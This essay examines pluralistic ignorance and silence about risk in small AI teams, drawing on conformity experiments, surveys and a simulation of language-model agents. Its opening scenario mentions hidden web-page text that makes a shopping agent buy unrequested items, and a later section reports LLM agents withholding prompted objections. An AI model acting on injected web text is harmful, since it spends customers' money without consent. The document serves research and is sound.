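# Pluralistic ignorance about risk inside small AI development teams

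## What pluralistic ignorance is and why small founder-led teams are exposed to it

Pluralistic ignorance is a state in which most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly believe that most of the others do not. Such a group can go ahead with something most of its members think is a mistake. For example, a hypothetical nine-person company is about to release an AI agent that can shop with a customer's card. Two days before the launch, a test shows that text hidden in a web page can sometimes make the agent buy things the customer never asked for. Six of the nine read the result and would prefer to delay the launch by two weeks. At the launch meeting, the founder goes through the schedule and asks if there is anything else. Each of the six notices that nobody has mentioned the test, concludes that the others have read the result and accept the risk, and says nothing. The company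 releases the agent on schedule.

Each of the six has a private doubt, an unspoken judgement that the release is riskier than the team is treating it. None of them has dissented, meaning that none has raised the doubt with someone who can act on it. They may well be right about the agent, but they are wrong in their second-order beliefs, their beliefs about what their colleagues believe.

### Origins of the idea

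The American social psychologist Floyd Allport described part of this idea in *Social Psychology* (1924), where he wrote of an "impression of universality", a person's sense that the whole group shares an attitude. The phrase "pluralistic ignorance" came in *Students' Attitudes* (1931), Daniel Katz and Allport's report on a survey of Syracuse University students.

That survey's best-known finding, as Miller (2023) retells it in *A Century of Pluralistic Ignorance*, is that most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, but consistently voted to exclude them and thought few other members felt as they did. Katz and Allport were more cautious. They reported that students attributed the exclusions to opinion in the group and its reputation, but suspected that this was partly a rationalisation of the students' own feelings, and called their interpretations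 "still somewhat hypothetical". They also found that no more than 5 per cent of students would admit Black students to close social relationships, which fits poorly with Miller's retelling. Anyone who investigates a bad release faces the same difficulty. An engineer who says afterwards "I would have waited, but the others were set on it" may have been wrong about what colleagues thought, or may be blaming them for a decision that seemed fine to the engineer at the time.

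For decades, most people who studied pluralistic ignorance studied large populations. Management researchers took up the idea only after more than 75 years of work on it, according to *Pluralistic ignorance*, an article on the concept's history and its uses in organisations. The sociologist Robert Merton associated the condition with groups whose members can hardly observe one another. On that view, nine people in one room should be at little risk of it.

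Miller thinks they are not, and gives two reasons. People overestimate how much their feelings show, so a worried engineer assumes that she looks worried, sees calm faces round the table, and infers that the others are calm. And even someone who knows she is faking calm tends to take other people's calm as genuine. In an experiment by Miller and McFarland, participants who didn't understand an assignment said they had been too embarrassed to ask about it, but thought the others hadn't asked because they had understood it.

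Hedged objections make this worse. Someone who wants to raise a doubt without causing a scene says "we should keep an eye on that injection thing" and believes she has objected. Miller notes that managers overestimate how clearly they deliver negative feedback, though they judge the clarity of their positive feedback fairly accurately.

*The Cultural Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the mismatch can arise without anyone hiding anything, because people change their own minds sooner than they revise their beliefs about what everybody else thinks. When a test result arrives two days before a launch, a team has very little time to revise those beliefs.

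Pluralistic ignorance overlaps with groupthink, information cascades and preference falsification. Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's account of how close-knit groups of competent people reach bad decisions, is broader and includes a mistaken sense of unanimity as one symptom. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines an information cascade as one where a person's best choice no longer depends on her own information, because other people's earlier choices outweigh it. An engineer who sees two colleagues sign off after their own tests may sensibly sign too, whatever her own test showed, and may sincerely think the release is sound. In pluralistic ignorance, she signs while still privately thinking it is unsound. Preference falsification is the economist Timur Kuran's term for "the selection of a public preference that differs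 from one's private preference" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). It describes what one person does, and she can do it even if she knows what everyone else thinks.

### Four reasons for silence

Suppose someone could take each of the nine aside and get an honest answer about why they said nothing. The answers would mostly be versions of these:

1. Real agreement: "The fault is minor and we can patch it next week."
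2. A false belief about colleagues: "I'd wait, but everyone else seems happy, so I've probably misjudged it."
3. Fear of punishment: "I'd wait, but the last person who held up a launch doesn't work here any more."
4. Futility: "I'd wait, but the date won't move whatever I say."

They all look the same to a founder, but they need different remedies. A founder who guesses wrong can put real effort into a remedy that does nothing.

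If a team really does agree but is wrong, more candour will not help. It needs better evidence about the agent, perhaps from an outside tester. If members have instead misjudged what their colleagues think, information about those opinions, such as the result of a private poll, should correct the mistake. Miller cites American Prohibition, whose supporters tried to suppress straw polls. When an objective count of opinion came, support for the ban collapsed. Miller expects corrections to work in small decision-making groups too, where members may be holding back out of respect for a majority that does not exist, but adds that people rarely move their estimates all the way to the new figure.

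Silence caused by fear is harder to fix, because a poll doesn't remove what people are afraid of. Miller points out that learning that most people agree with you may lower your estimate of how many would rebuke you without lowering your estimate of the chance that somebody will. In a company with one boss, the rebuke people fear is the boss's. The remedy has to make speaking up safer, through anonymity, protection, or a founder who has visibly taken bad news well before.

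Futility falls in between. A person who felt powerless because she thought she was alone may speak once she learns that she isn't. But that works only where the number of people who object can affect the decision. If the founder decides regardless of how many object, people need to see an objection have an effect, or someone needs stop authority, a named person's right to halt a release without the leader's consent.

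A formula in Gavrilets and colleagues separates the reasons rather neatly, although they built it for whole societies choosing between an old norm and a new one. Adapted to a doubter in a release meeting (the adaptation is not theirs), the value of speaking up is

$$u = b - c + k_1 y + k_2 \tilde{y}$$

and silence scores zero. Here $b$ is what she expects speaking to achieve and $c$ is what it will cost her. Her own attitude is $y$, from −1 (ship) to 1 (wait), and $\tilde{y}$ is her belief about the average attitude of the others. The two $k$ terms are weights. Real agreement is then a low or negative $y$, a false belief is a $\tilde{y}$ that is too low, fear is a high $c$, and futility is a $b$ near zero.

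A made-up example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose both weights are 1, $y$ is 0.5, $b$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.5. If she thinks the others lean towards shipping, at −0.4, then $u$ is −0.2 and she keeps quiet. If she learns that they lean towards waiting, at 0.3, $u$ rises to 0.5 and she speaks. But if the founder has a temper and $c$ is 1.2, learning this leaves $u$ at −0.2, and she stays silent even though she knows that most of her colleagues agree with her.

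The reasons also reinforce one another. If two of the six doubters stay silent out of fear, they look content, and the other four will probably assume they are. Fear in a few people can therefore create a false belief among colleagues who had nothing to be afraid of.

### How much silence should change an estimate

Ruth is one of the six. Before the meeting, she doesn't know what her eight colleagues think, so she gives each of them a 50% chance of having doubts. That includes the founder, who could read out a schedule without being sure of it. Then all eight say nothing about the test. What should she now believe about their doubts?

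How much a team member can infer from a colleague's silence depends on how often people with doubts speak up. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the colleague has doubts. She also assumes that people with doubts speak up 60% of the time and that people without doubts never raise any. There is then a 50% chance that the colleague is content and silent, and a 20% chance that the colleague has doubts but stays silent (40% of the 50%). Given silence, the chance of doubts is therefore 20 in 70, or 29%. If people with doubts on this team in fact speak up only 5% of the time, the chance is 47.5 in 97.5, or 49%, barely below the 50% she started with.

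Real rates are probably nearer the low end than people would like. The American Association of Critical-Care Nurses reported in *Cultures of Silence Threaten Patient Safety, Innovation* (2026) that 32% of more than 3,500 clinicians and healthcare administrators said they speak up when they witness potentially harmful activities among colleagues, up from 10% in 2005. These figures only suggest a range to try, because hospital staff reported their own conduct and the survey measured how many people speak up, not how often they do.

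| How often doubters speak up | Chance that a silent colleague has doubts | Expected doubters among eight silent colleagues | Expected doubters on the team, with Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 2.3 | 3.3 of 9 |
| 32% | 40% | 3.2 | 4.2 of 9 |
| 10% | 47% | 3.8 | 4.8 of 9 |
| 5% | 49% | 3.9 | 4.9 of 9 |

The last column is the one that does the damage. On her own assumption Ruth belongs to a minority of about three. At 5% she should expect to be in a bare majority. (She is in a majority of six, but nothing in the meeting could have told her that.)

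Ruth's guess of 60% was strange because she ignored her one direct observation of how doubters on this team behave, which was her own behavior, much as the confused participants in Miller and McFarland's experiment did.

She could also have noticed that complete silence was unlikely if doubters usually spoke up. If each colleague had an even chance of having doubts and doubters spoke up 60% of the time, all eight would stay silent only about 6% of the time, compared with about 82% if doubters spoke up 5% of the time. If she had initially thought the two rates equally likely, she should have left the meeting about 93% sure of the lower one.

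That last step treats the eight as independent, but they all read the same test. If the result had been reassuring, they might all have been content, and their silence would be no surprise. Complete silence is consistent with a team where nobody has doubts or one where doubters don't speak. It is hard to reconcile with what Ruth has roughly assumed, that a few people have doubts and would voice them while the rest are content.

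### What a small founder-led team adds

Here, a founder-led team means a team of roughly 3 to 50 people in which one founder hires, pays and makes the final decisions. There is little direct evidence about silence in AI teams of this size, so most of what follows is an argument from how such companies are structured, supported by evidence from other settings.

In a small founder-led team, the founder who would hear an objection also controls jobs and equity. An engineer with three years of shares still to vest could lose a lot by damaging that relationship. UNLEASH (2026), a trade publication, describes research by Morrison, See and Pan in which a sense of powerlessness increased employees' silence and a listener who seemed open reduced it. So a founder's control over pay and jobs need not keep employees silent. Much depends on how the founder behaves and on psychological safety, the team's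 shared belief that nobody will punish or humiliate a member for speaking up.

Founders also tend to hire people who believe in the mission. Brookings' *Researchers united*, an essay on the influence of AI companies' technical staff, mentions an urge at some AI labs to hire only "true believers" who will be less critical. This probably produces more real agreement, but it also gives every doubter a reason to think she is the exception, because she knows everyone else said they believed in the mission when they interviewed.

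A founder's visibility can also distort the team's idea of what its members think. Miller describes communities in which one loud member skewed everyone's idea of the group: an especially devout resident in a study of religious practice, and a very strict vegan in a vegetarian student house. A founder who pays everyone's salary and talks about the launch every day makes up a much larger share of what the team hears, and people may mistake that enthusiasm for the average.

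Very small companies rarely have a separate safety function. Where one exists, raising problems is somebody's job, so objections are routine and that person's silence is some evidence that nothing is wrong. Without one, engineers have to volunteer objections directly to the person who set the deadline, and each can assume that a colleague is better placed to do so. This encourages a sense that objecting is futile as much as a fear of doing it.

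Nobody on a small team is anonymous, either. Allport thought that conformity was firmer in small towns than in cities because small-town crowds consist of people who all know one another. He was describing America in the 1920s and had no data, but the mechanism applies easily enough to small teams. In a company of nine, colleagues can more or less tell who wrote an unsigned note that mentions hidden text in web pages.

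One frank meeting may not end pluralistic ignorance for long. In *The Evolution of Pluralistic Ignorance*, Lütz and Wardil (2024) simulated groups in which everyone starts silent and takes the silence as the norm. Each member in turn then either copies the others or shows their real inclination. Many members were showing their real inclination by the end of a meeting but were silent again at the start of the next. This relapse is built into the model because every simulated group starts silent with newly drawn members, whereas real colleagues remember who said what. Still, many real meetings also start in silence. When copying was very common in the simulation, the private inclination died out too, and the silence came to reflect real agreement.

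There is a decent case that small teams are less exposed, because people who talk all day, eat together and know each other's habits may have a better idea of what their colleagues think. Katz and Allport expected false impressions of agreement to take hold most easily where people know least about what others feel. Each conversation also covers a larger share of a small team. Suppose Ruth keeps her mistaken 60%, but before the meeting two colleagues tell her over lunch that they would wait. Her expected count rises from 3.3 to 4.7 of nine, just over half, whereas in a company of 300 the same two conversations would barely change the expected share.

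Whether more contact protects a team depends on what people say to each other. It helps, as Miller argues, when the false belief comes from having heard from too few colleagues, but it can make things worse when those colleagues are all pretending to be confident. A team that jokes about its own bad test results is probably in good shape, while constant cheerful talk about the launch gives doubters more reason to think they are alone.

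None of these conditions requires a small company. A group of eight inside a large laboratory can have one lead who writes reviews and influences promotions, a shared stake in meeting a deadline, and no realistic anonymity. Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought*, covered a government-commissioned report according to which workers at some of the leading AI companies had significant concerns about the safety of their work. Those workers may or may not have known of each other's concerns. A large laboratory will usually have a safety department, but it is of little use to the group unless one of them is willing to take a doubt past their own lead.

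## What the conformity experiments show about silence in small groups

Ruth and her colleagues are fictional, but psychologists have produced much the same silence in real people, in groups small enough for everyone to watch each other. Nearly all the participants were students, and none of them worked for anyone in the room, so the percentages from these experiments can't reliably predict what would happen in a launch meeting. The participants' reasons for keeping quiet may still apply there.

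### The smoke-filled room and the confusing text

Latané and Darley (1968), in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, sat male Columbia University students in a waiting room with a questionnaire and let smoke in through a small wall vent. The smoke continued for six minutes or until someone reported it, and by the end of the six minutes it obscured the view. Of the 24 students who waited alone, 18 (75%) reported it. Ten others each waited with two actors who looked at the smoke, shrugged and went back to their forms. One of the ten reported it, while the other nine coughed, rubbed their eyes, waved the fumes away and kept working on the questionnaire.

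In the version of the smoke experiment most like a team, Latané and Darley put three real participants in the room together, with no actors. Somebody reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups. Students on their own reported it 75% of the time. If each group member had been as likely to report it, the chance of all three staying silent would have been 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or under 2%, so somebody would have reported it in 98% of groups. Three groups in eight implies a rate of about 15% per person. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap between 38% and 98% is too big for that to matter much.

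Most people who were with others sat still, whatever they had first thought of the smoke. A student who expected the other two to act as people do when alone would make Ruth's mistake and take their stillness as a sign that they saw no danger.

Some of the delay came before the students had noticed the smoke and could judge whether it was dangerous. Within five seconds, 63% of those waiting alone had noticed it, compared with 26% of those waiting with others, perhaps because people in a room with strangers politely keep their eyes on their own work. Similarly, part of a real team's silence may come from members who haven't opened the test report.

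The students who stayed silent said they had decided that the smoke was something else, such as steam, vapour from the air conditioning or smog that the experimenters had piped in to simulate city life. Two thought it was a "truth gas". By their own account, they had not believed that the building was on fire and been too shy to mention it. Nearly all of them denied that the other people in the room had influenced them.

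If that account is honest, the smoke-filled room is only partly a case of pluralistic ignorance. The students' private alarm had faded by the end, leaving something closer to real agreement, which they had reached by reading one another's impassive faces. But they may have revised an embarrassing memory, the same problem that Katz and Allport had with their fraternity members. Either way, someone who asks after a launch meeting who had doubts may find fewer doubters than there were that morning.

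In work reported in their 1987 paper *Pluralistic ignorance*, Miller and McFarland gave students a text that was very hard to follow and let them go and ask the experimenter about it. The students remained privately confused. Those who read it alone did not ask, and they overestimated how many others would. Those who read it in groups saw that nobody else was asking either, and took the others' silence as a sign that they understood.

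The two results are consistent, since people who expect others to ask when they are confused will read a lack of questions as a lack of confusion. In another of the 1987 experiments, participants rated themselves higher than the average person on traits that hold people back socially, which suggests where that expectation comes from. They apparently thought of themselves as unusually timid and of everyone else as fairly frank.

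Nobody could fire the students in this study or mark them down. At worst, they risked looking slow in front of an experimenter. A team may likewise be silent even if its founder is right that it has no reason to be afraid.

### Asch's line judgements

In Solomon Asch's much more famous experiments, people instead had to contradict a group out loud to answer correctly. Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, tested 123 male college students. Each sat with a group of actors posing as fellow students, and everyone in turn called out which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the actors all gave the same wrong answer before the real student's turn.

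In those rounds the students gave a wrong answer 36.8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for people who judged the same lines without a group.

That leaves nearly two thirds of the answers correct, which many accounts of the experiment omit. According to the British Psychological Society (BPS), a review of 20 recent textbooks found that 16 gave the proportion of students who went along with the group at least once (75%), but none gave the proportion who defied it at least once (95%). Most of Asch's students did both. Likewise, an engineer who says nothing at one launch meeting may well speak at the next.

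Some of the variations on the experiment that Asch described in papers between 1951 and 1956 are more directly relevant to teams than the main result.

| What the student faced | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| No group | Under 1% |
| Two opponents | 13.6% |
| Three opponents | 31.8% |
| The full group | 36.8% |
| The full group, except for one person who answered correctly | About a quarter of the rate without that person |
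| The full group, except for one person whose answer was even worse | 9% |
| The full group, but the student wrote his answer down privately | About a third of the public rate |

In Asch's conformity experiments, a single opponent had almost no effect on a subject's answers, but three had nearly as much effect as any larger number, up to the 15 he tested. A team of four can therefore put its one doubter under almost as much pressure to conform as a larger group would.

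The most useful rows for a team are the two about an ally, one other person who openly breaks with the apparent majority. An ally who gave the right answer removed about three quarters of the errors. That could be because the ally supplied evidence, a second pair of eyes on the same lines. But the person who gave an even worse answer than the majority supplied no such evidence, and errors still fell to 9%. What seems to have freed the students was mostly the sight of somebody disagreeing and surviving it. On a team, the first person to object may therefore help colleagues whose worries are quite different from hers. (These allies appeared to mean what they said. A devil's advocate, whom everyone knows to be playing a part, is a different case.)

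Losing an ally can increase conformity. In one variation, the ally answered correctly for the first few rounds and then joined the majority, and the student's errors rose back to about the level seen with a unanimous group. In another, the ally said he had an appointment with the dean and left. According to Themantic Education's *Key Study*, a teaching summary, errors rose again, but by less than when the ally changed sides. An engineer who objects and later gives way may leave her colleagues nearly as isolated as they were before she spoke. It would have been better for them if she had objected and then left the meeting.

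Much depends on the first objection, because it gives the other doubters an ally. Suppose that each of the six doubters at the launch meeting independently has a 5% chance of being willing to speak before anyone else has. The chance that at least one of them is willing is 26%. If each doubter's chance rises to 15%, which is still low, the group's chance rises to 62%.

Asch measured how hard people find it to speak once they believe they are alone, however they came to believe it. Strictly speaking, none of his students was in a state of pluralistic ignorance, because each was right that everyone else had given a different answer, and there was no hidden majority on the student's side. Miller and McFarland's study shows how people in a group can come to believe they are alone without anyone stating an opinion.

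Asch's result has replicated fairly well. Rod Bond and Peter Smith's 1996 meta-analysis pooled 133 studies from 17 countries that used line-judgement tasks like his. They found that conformity had declined in American studies since the 1950s and was higher in more collectivist countries. Franzen and Mader (2023) report in *The power of social influence* that the average error rate in the 44 strictest replications was 25%. They then ran their own version at the University of Bern.

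In a replication of Asch's line experiment, each of 210 participants, mostly students, sat in a room with five actors. In six of ten rounds, the actors all chose the same wrong line. Participants whose pay did not depend on their answers were wrong 33% of the time in those rounds, close to the figure Asch found some seventy years earlier. The error rate ranged from 10% in one round to 47% in another.

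Franzen and Mader also asked participants five questions about politics, after the actors had all said yes or all said no. Among participants, 72% supported more power for trade unions when the actors did, and 29% when the actors opposed it. Over the five questions the average gap was 38 percentage points, which Franzen and Mader describe as strikingly close to the result for lines. That comparison somewhat overstates the effect on political answers, because the error rate for lines measures how often one majority moves people away from an answer they get right when alone, while the 38 points measure the difference between the effects of two opposing majorities. If both majorities had equal influence, each would account for about 19 points. That is still a large shift on matters that people might be expected to have views about, especially since they heard no arguments, only the actors' answers.

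Personality explained little about who conformed. Franzen and Mader measured intelligence, self-esteem, the need for approval and five broad personality traits, and only openness had a clear relationship with conformity in the whole sample. Their short questionnaires may have missed something, but the results give little support to a founder who hopes to solve the problem by hiring confident people.

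### Learning from others and avoiding their disapproval

People go along with a group for two broad reasons. They may treat what others do as evidence, or they may want to avoid looking foolish or disloyal. Psychologists call these informational and normative influence, terms that go back to a 1955 paper by Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard. On a team, the two call for different remedies. If an engineer is keeping quiet to avoid disapproval, she still has her doubt, and someone can draw it out by making it safe or easy to state. But if she has taken her colleagues' calm as evidence, she may have no doubt left to state, and she would have needed to write down her view before seeing how they reacted.

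Asch's written version comes closest to isolating the effect of disapproval. The student heard the same wrong answers, and so had the same evidence, but he wrote his own answer down and the group would never hear it. Errors fell by about two thirds, so most of the effect seems to have depended on an audience. The remaining third measures how much students trusted the group over their own eyes, but only roughly, because the experimenter would still read their answers. Asch's interviews also suggest a mix of trust in the group and reluctance to disagree openly. Some students who had gone along told him they had decided that they must be wrong and the others right. Others knew the group was wrong but didn't want to stand out or spoil his results. Some suspected that the others were just copying the first speaker, but went along anyway.

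The smoke-filled room experiment, particularly the version with two actors, comes closest to isolating learning. Nobody expressed a view that a student would have had to contradict, and the students' explanations suggest that their reading of the smoke had changed. It isn't a clean test, though, because someone who runs out shouting about a fire risks looking silly. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* recounts that Latané and Darley thought bystanders put on a calm front for this reason. Both processes were probably at work in the groups of three real participants, with each student keeping a straight face to avoid embarrassment and the other two inferring from it that there was no fire.

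Miller and McFarland's students were avoiding disapproval too, but the false lesson they learned was about one another, not about the text.

Paying people for correct answers is another way to separate the two reasons for conforming. It gives people who go along only to avoid awkwardness a reason to stop, but not people who believe the group. Franzen and Mader gave half their participants one Swiss franc for each line they judged correctly, and the error rate fell from 33% to 25%. For some people, then, even a small payment outweighed the awkwardness. About three quarters of the errors remained, and nobody knows how many of them a larger payment would have removed.

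Earlier studies disagree about how incentives affect conformity, and the most instructive experiment found effects in both directions. Baron and colleagues, whose work Franzen and Mader summarise, had 90 participants try to identify people they had seen, alongside two actors who agreed on wrong answers. Some participants could win $20 for being among the most accurate. The prize cut conformity by about half, to 15%, when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard.

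With 90 people spread over four conditions, that result could be chance, but it makes sense. People who have a reason to care will say what they see when the answer is clear, and look harder for clues, including other people's opinions, when it isn't. Whether a shopping agent is safe enough to release is a hard question, so a founder who opens the meeting by saying how much depends on the decision might push people towards whatever the majority appears to think, while trying to do the opposite.

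### From strangers in a laboratory to a founder's team

None of the experiments described so far included a boss or a group that would meet again. The tasks took minutes, and most of them didn't matter to anyone. The smoke experiment is an exception, because those students thought, at least for a moment, that they might be in danger, and most of those who were with others still sat there. A release decision differs from these experiments in some ways that make silence more likely and others that make it less likely.

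Conformity should be stronger when people can't see the right answer. Asch's students could look at the lines again, but nobody can directly observe the chance that a hostile web page will make the agent spend a customer's money. Bond and Smith found more conformity when the lines were harder to tell apart, which fits the result that Baron and colleagues got with their hard task. Even an engineer who has seen the agent fail can't be certain how often it will fail among real customers, so her colleagues' apparent confidence is more likely to sway her.

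Going along with the group is also easier in a meeting than it was in Asch's laboratory. His students had to call out an answer in every round, and those who went along often had to say something they could see was false. Ruth only had to stay silent, and most people find it much more comfortable to leave a problem unmentioned than to deny that it exists. If a third of answers were wrong when going along meant stating a falsehood, the share of doubters who stay silent in a meeting could easily be higher.

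Other differences should make dissent easier for Ruth than for Asch's students. She had more than a few seconds, so she could run the test again, sleep on it or talk to a colleague in the kitchen. A real majority is also less likely to hold firm than Asch's actors, whom he had told not to waver. Five of Ruth's eight colleagues shared her doubt and might have said so if she had gone first. Professional knowledge should help as well, because an engineer who ran the test knows things about it that the others don't, while Asch's students had no special knowledge of lines. That last point is plausible but unproven, and Franzen and Mader call for studies of people who are not students.

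The conformity experiments also leave open whether it matters that the participants were strangers. Friends may find it easier to disagree, since one objection won't end the friendship, but they also have more to lose if the disagreement goes badly. In a small company, both are often true of the same two people.

The absence of a boss in the experiments is harder to account for. Fear of a founder should make more people keep quiet, but it should also make their silence weaker evidence that they agree. *The Irrationality of Pluralistic Ignorance*, a philosophy paper, compares a dictator's adviser with a student in a difficult class. The adviser knows that the dictator has had people killed for disagreeing, so she can infer that her fellow advisers would praise his plan whether or not they believed in it. Their praise is therefore almost no evidence of what they think. The student has less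 reason to doubt that his classmates' silence is sincere, because they might well put up with a little embarrassment to learn something. The paper argues that he should still suspend judgement, since he knows, as Ruth did, that his own silence is misleading.

Onlookers, at least, seem to recognize that people may vote against their private beliefs. In an experiment in *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes* (2025), participants judged which of two designs each of several speakers privately thought better, and which the speaker would vote for in public. Participants expected votes to differ from private beliefs when the situation involved a popular person, but to match them when it involved an anonymous person.

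If people inside a team reason the same way, a frightening founder will produce plenty of silence but comparatively little false belief about colleagues, because everyone will know why the others are quiet. The false belief should be most common under a pleasant, admired founder, because nobody will see a reason for a doubter to hold back, and people will take silence for agreement. This is a guess from thin evidence, since being popular is different from having the power to fire someone, and the onlookers had no doubts of their own to hide. But it suggests that the friendliest small teams, whose founders worry least about candour, could be the most exposed to pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense.

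### Simulated groups of language-model agents

No one has run these experiments on the staff of small AI companies. An August 2026 study has some of the missing elements, including workplaces, authority figures and a majority that privately objects, but its participants were language models.

YS (2026), in *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes*, simulated discussions among 20 agents running on the same model. The prompts gave 16 agents a private objection to a policy, such as a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers that a respected local figure had endorsed, and gave the other four sincere support for it. YS ran 100 scenarios on each of eight models. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of the agents with an objection did not express it in the discussion. YS also asked agents on three of the models what percentage of the group privately objected. The average guesses ranged from 42% to 66%,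 when the true figure was 80%.

The agents' behavior may be weak evidence about people, even though it looks just like pluralistic ignorance. Their private objections came from the prompt, so no agent had come to doubt the policy by looking at evidence. The agents were also told in the prompt that others seemed to support the policy, and that their goal was to share their thoughts while fitting in. Those that went along may simply have been following these instructions.

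YS tested this by removing both instructions. Conformity fell for most of the models but still ranged from 52% to 92%, and YS concludes that it emerges from the interaction. The instructions alone therefore can't explain the conformity, but the models may have been reproducing a style. They have learned from much human writing in which people in meetings are tactful, and developers have trained them further to be agreeable. An agent has no job or reputation to protect, so even when its words match an employee's, the cause may be different.

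The scoring adds to the uncertainty. YS used keywords to sort statements into support, opposition and neutral, and counted neutral statements as conforming. An agent that asked for more detail about the timetable could therefore count as having hidden its objection. But when people checked the results for one model, they found 70% conformity, compared with 58% from the keyword scoring, so the headline figures may not be too high.

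Some of the results also look unlike human behaviour. The authority behind a policy made little difference to the agents, who conformed about as much when a few peers had casually mentioned liking it as when a chief executive had ordered it. But changing the model could shift the conformity rate by 30 points, and there is no way to tell which of the eight models most resembles an engineer.

The clearest contrast with Asch is that a single ally removed most of the errors in his groups but usually changed little in the groups of AI agents in YS. After two rounds of discussion, YS added a message from someone who openly objected and asked if anyone else felt the same. This raised open opposition by more than 30 points in 48% of scenarios for GPT-4o, but in at most 26% for each of the other seven models, and in none for one of them. The set-ups differ, since Asch's allies usually disagreed from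 the start, while the agents had already spent two rounds agreeing with one another.

YS then tried stronger messages on four of the models. Agents running on GPT-4o responded in 64% of scenarios when the objector mentioned having talked privately to several people with the same concerns, but in only 25% when the objector announced that an anonymous poll had found 80% of the group opposed. This is not a reason to avoid polling a team, because there is no reason to think that engineers react to a poll as GPT-4o does. YS had no matching human groups to compare with the agents, and lists such a comparison as the next step.

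## What is known about silence over risk inside AI companies

To find out whether Ruth's team had pluralistic ignorance, a researcher would have to ask all nine people whether they would delay the release and how many of their colleagues they think would. If six would delay it but most of them guess that only one or two others agree, the team has pluralistic ignorance. If they guess correctly and still say nothing, they are probably afraid to speak up or think it would be futile. Nobody appears to have published a study in which members of a small AI team were asked both questions. The closest is YS's simulation, in which the participants were language models.

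The existing evidence comes mostly from large companies and covers related matters, such as how often people say they keep quiet and what happened to some who spoke up. It reasonably supports the idea that fear and a sense of futility are common. There is almost no evidence on whether people misjudge their colleagues' views, because almost nobody has looked for it.

### Surveys of people who build software

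*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful of the surveys, though it is only partly about AI. It covered 217 software practitioners from more than 100 companies. Of these, 123 said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and most of those 123 answered further questions about what they could do about these issues.

| What practitioners who saw ethical issues reported | Number | Share |
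|---|---|---|
| Felt that their opinions on the issues were valued | 75 of 123 | 61% |
| Could rarely or never intervene | 30 of 121 | 25% |
| Rarely or never gave senior colleagues their view | 23 of 122 | 19% |
| Thought their view rarely or never influenced the product | 31 of 116 | 27% |

About four in five of those who saw a problem told someone senior what they thought more often than "rarely". That is more encouraging than the survey of critical-care nurses, in which 32% said they spoke up, but "ethical issues" was a broad category here that included privacy, accessibility and energy use. It is much easier to tell a manager that an app works badly with a screen reader than to tell a founder to postpone a launch.

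People who gave their views more often also tended to say that those views influenced the product (a rank correlation of 0.585, where 1 would be a perfect match). Perhaps people keep speaking up when they see it work, as one would expect if people often stay silent because they think speaking up is pointless. But influential people may instead get more chances to speak, or frequent talkers may overrate their influence.

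Olson and colleagues asked practitioners about their own concerns and those they attributed to users, and the two lists of issues didn't differ significantly. The researchers didn't ask practitioners about their colleagues' concerns, and with 217 people spread over so many companies, any answers would have been hard to check against what those colleagues thought.

In October 2026, *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. More than half said this had happened more than once.

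Both surveys could be right about the same people, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose an engineer has one concern a month and a 90% chance of voicing each one. The chance that she keeps at least one to herself within a year is $1 - 0.9^{12}$, or 72%, and within two years it is 92%. She would probably be counted in Movchan's 82% and also among the people who regularly tell their seniors what they think. Ruth needed to know how likely a doubter is to speak at a given meeting, and the share of people who have ever kept quiet is a poor guide to that.

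Movchan's question also covered only silence from people who felt that speaking was risky, so someone who said nothing only because she assumed her calm colleagues knew better had no reason to answer yes. When the survey asked why people had kept quiet, 42% mentioned a fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% a fear of losing equity. The survey is therefore evidence about fear, and fairly imprecise evidence, since "AI workers" could include anyone from a laboratory researcher to a marketing manager at a chatbot company. The worry about equity should also apply at small start-ups, where the founder hands out the shares.

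Movchan also found that 72% would personally support a memorandum to pause AI capability. If so, many of the people who kept quiet probably worked with someone who shared their unease. To find out whether they knew this, a survey would need to ask what they thought their colleagues believed.

Some people say nothing about risk because they aren't worried. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes an analysis of the concerns of nearly 4,000 AI researchers, most of whom worried about everyday problems in how people use AI rather than about catastrophe. Among the 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophic risk. Both results concern AI in general rather than a particular release, but if a similar pattern holds for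 product risks, some quiet team members may have no doubts to reveal because nobody has explained the problem to them. A private poll would correctly count them as unconcerned.

### What practitioners tell interviewers

Most research on how companies handle AI's risks relies on interviews. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, with 27 participants on average, and 28 used surveys. Only two included controlled experiments.

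Interviews are a good way to learn why someone kept quiet but a bad way to detect pluralistic ignorance, because a person who is wrong about her colleagues' views will report the mistake as fact. When an engineer tells an interviewer that nobody else on her team cares about safety, she may be right, or she may have misread her colleagues, as Ruth had when she left the launch meeting.

The interviews mostly show that employees find it futile to push for responsible AI work. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this work less priority than other AI development. Employees often meet resistance from leaders when they argue for work that would cost money or delay a launch. In several studies, practitioners described their colleagues' frustration as well as their own, so at least some of them knew they were not alone, though knowing this didn't help them much.

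Start-ups did worse than large technology companies. Practitioners in small firms said they knew it was important to check their models for bias or make them explainable, but the pressure to survive left little time for it. The review has little other evidence about companies of roughly the relevant size, and these accounts suggest that many people there stay silent about risk because they realistically judge that the budget is too small to address it.

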